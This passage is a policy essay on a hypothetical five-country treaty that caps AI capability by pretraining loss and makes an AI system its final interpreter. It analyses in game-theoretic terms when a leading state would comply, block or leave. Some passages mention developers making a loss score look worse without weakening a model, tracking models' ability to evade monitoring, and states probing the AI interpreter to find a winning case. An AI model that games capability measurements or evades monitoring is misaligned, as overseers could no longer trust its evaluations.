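A cap on AI would also be harder to rebuild than a trade court. Two countries can gain from trading under common rules even if a third stays outside. But if the country with the most capable AI left a pact that limited capability, the remaining members would be restraining themselves while it moved ahead. They would have more reason to keep common safety standards than to keep the cap. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that "middle powers" could gain some leverage by opening their markets only to AI agents that meet certain standards.

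Five years without a substitute, while the remaining governments still claimed to want a final interpreter, would be good evidence against this prediction.

### An invented pact that caps AI by perplexity

An invented treaty, based on a measure that AI companies are already discussing, can show how these pressures work together. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On November 30, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

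Under their plan, AI laboratories would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that gives each one a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower, so limiting a model's capability means setting a minimum perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. For *N* words with predicted probabilities *p*, the loss is −(1/*N*) times the sum of ln *p*, which gives 1.39 for the first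 model and 0.69 for the second.

A model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so a treaty that limits loss has to specify the text. The limit may also bind much sooner than the negotiators expected. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on material from its own code, and in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would reach a limit set 0.156 below the lowest current loss in about one year at the new pace, instead of about seven at the old one.

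The score also misses the second stage of training. A model first learns from large amounts of text, and developers measure its loss at this stage. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing well at tasks such as solving problems or writing code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, notes that loss does not depend on this second stage. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

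A limit on loss could even stop the weaker of two models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. According to the same article, Kaplan also objects that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. He wants to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

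Suppose five countries sign a treaty based on perplexity. No party may let a developer train a model with a loss below 1.00 on an agreed text. Its aim, stated in the preamble, is to keep AI capability at a level that people can monitor. An AI system has the final say on what the treaty means. The treaty does not mention reinforcement learning because country A, home of the leading developer, refused to limit it and country B refused to exempt it.

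A's developer then trains a model with a loss of 1.02 and uses reinforcement learning to make it much more capable. B complains that the cap is pointless if a developer can avoid it this way. A answers that it promised to respect a number and has done so, and that everyone knew about reinforcement learning when they signed.

The interpreter rules for B. It holds that a model breaks the cap if reinforcement learning has made it as capable as a model below the floor would normally be. A protests that the interpreter has replaced a number with a test that A had expressly refused. If the interpreter had ruled for A, B could have protested that the ruling made the cap pointless. Interpreting the text better would not have satisfied both, since each had signed only because the text left the question open.

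### When blocking pays

A's next step depends on how the interpreter stays in office. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 a year more to A than having no treaty, and A would lose *c* a year by obeying the ruling. If A would lose less by defying the ruling and accepting retaliation, *c* is that smaller loss instead. Staying in the treaty is then worth 10 − *c* a year to A, and leaving is worth 0.

A could also try to shut the interpreter down. The ruling would then have no effect, because nobody could assess A's new models under it. The other countries would mostly keep to the cap, but A would lose 3 a year from weaker trust and another 1 from their anger. Blocking is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 to A. That is always better than leaving, and better than complying when *c* is more than 4.

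The table shows A's best choice over the next six years under three renewal rules, with its annual payoff in brackets. The fixed-term results assume that nobody can remove the interpreter early and that every party must approve its successor.

| Renewal rule | Ruling costs A 3 a year | Ruling costs A 6 a year | Ruling costs A 13 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree to renew, every year | Comply (7) | Block (6) | Block (6) |
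| Everyone must agree to remove | Comply (7) | Comply (4) | Leave (0) |
| Fixed term, two years left | Comply, then approve a successor (7) | Comply (4), then block (6) | Comply (−3), then block (6) |
| Fixed term, five years left | Comply, then approve a successor (7) | Comply (4), then block (6) | Leave (0) |

If everyone must agree to renew the interpreter, A never needs to leave the treaty, because it can disable the part it dislikes and keep most of the benefits. The United States was in this position at the WTO. The danger also grows with time, since every party has the same veto. If the interpreter issues one ruling a year, and one in ten leaves the loser worse off by more than 4, the interpreter has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten years, however accurate its rulings are.

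Requiring every member's agreement to remove the interpreter protects it but risks losing members. A state that loses a case needs the winner's consent to remove the interpreter, so it obeys rulings it would otherwise have blocked. But it leaves the treaty when a ruling harms it more than the whole treaty benefits it. The United States did something similar when it ended its general consent to the World Court's jurisdiction.

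Under a fixed term, A's response to an adverse ruling depends on how many years remain. If a ruling lowers A's payoff by 13 a year with two years left, A stays, because it takes a net loss of 6 and then gains 24 over four years of blocking. With five years left, it would lose 15 and gain only 6, so it leaves at once. The fixed term only postpones A's veto. To remove it, the treaty would also have to name a successor, or a way to choose one without A's consent.

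These results depend most on how well the treaty works without its interpreter. Blocking did the United States fairly little harm because most trade still took place under the WTO's tariff commitments. If the cap on AI lost most of its value to A once nobody could settle disputes, so that A lost 8 from weaker trust instead of 3, blocking would be worth only 1. A would then obey a ruling even if it lost 6 by doing so. Countries that fear each other's AI may be in this position, although the country with the most advanced AI has less to fear than the others.

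### Where an AI differs from the Appellate Body

Governments can test an AI interpreter before they sign, which weakens the prediction that they will accuse it of overreach. A and B could have asked it whether reinforcement learning counted. A would then have had to bargain for different wording, refuse to sign, or sign with a good idea of how a dispute would end. If it signed anyway, its later protest would be less convincing. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could examine the drafting history to find out what the model had predicted and whether the parties had raised the point and dropped it. They note that some people would treat even reluctant silence as consent.

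Testing also lets the parties look for national bias, which could reduce suspicion of the developer. But nobody can ask about a training method that does not exist yet. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories held back by a limit on the first stage of training could use the time to find better methods. Testing might also prevent treaties that A and B could sign only while neither knew the answer.

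The strongest reason to doubt that governments will fight over renewals is that a model has no term that expires, and the parties can keep it unchanged. The American blockade worked because Appellate Body members' terms ran out one after another. If the treaty named one version of the model and kept it running by default, a party would have no renewal to veto.

The pace of improvement in this field can rise sevenfold within a year, however, so a frozen interpreter will soon face techniques that did not exist when it was frozen. The parties would then depend on their power to correct it, which makes the prediction about near-unanimity more important. If they decide to allow updates, they will again argue over who must approve them.

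They could also give every party a copy of the interpreter. No single host or funder could then shut it down, which further weakens the prediction about blocking. Each government could inspect and test its own copy, which might ease suspicion of the developer, though it would not reveal everything about how the developer trained the model. The prediction that willing states will rebuild becomes stronger, because they would only have to keep running their existing copies.

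Copies of the interpreter might even make governments more willing to let it rule on security questions, because government A could run a copy on secret evidence inside its own buildings and send government B only the verdict. B would have to trust that A had used an unaltered copy and given it all the relevant facts, so the two would still need some form of inspection. A could also test thousands of versions of its case on its own copy and submit one that won.

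The largest difference would arise if the interpreter also enforced its rulings, for example by controlling access to the computers developers use for training. WTO members can ignore a ruling and accept retaliation, but A could not do so under such a treaty, and it might have no way to block the interpreter afterwards. The prediction that losers will attack renewals would then fail, but states would probably resist before signing instead.

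Suppose A sees a 20 percent chance of a ruling that would cost it 60 a year. If it can block the interpreter, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 a year on average. If it can only leave, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can do neither, the treaty is worth 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2, and A should refuse to sign. A government that considers only its own risks will therefore ask for a veto, even though giving other governments the same veto makes the interpreter less likely to last.

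The likely compromise is an off switch, and the parties would have to agree on who could use it. If any one party could, the treaty would have the same weakness as the WTO. If all five had to agree, the switch would not protect A from a ruling in B's favor, since B could refuse to use it. If two or three had to agree, A could stop the interpreter only by persuading others that it had gone wrong. A might still reject that rule if it expected to be outvoted on its own security.
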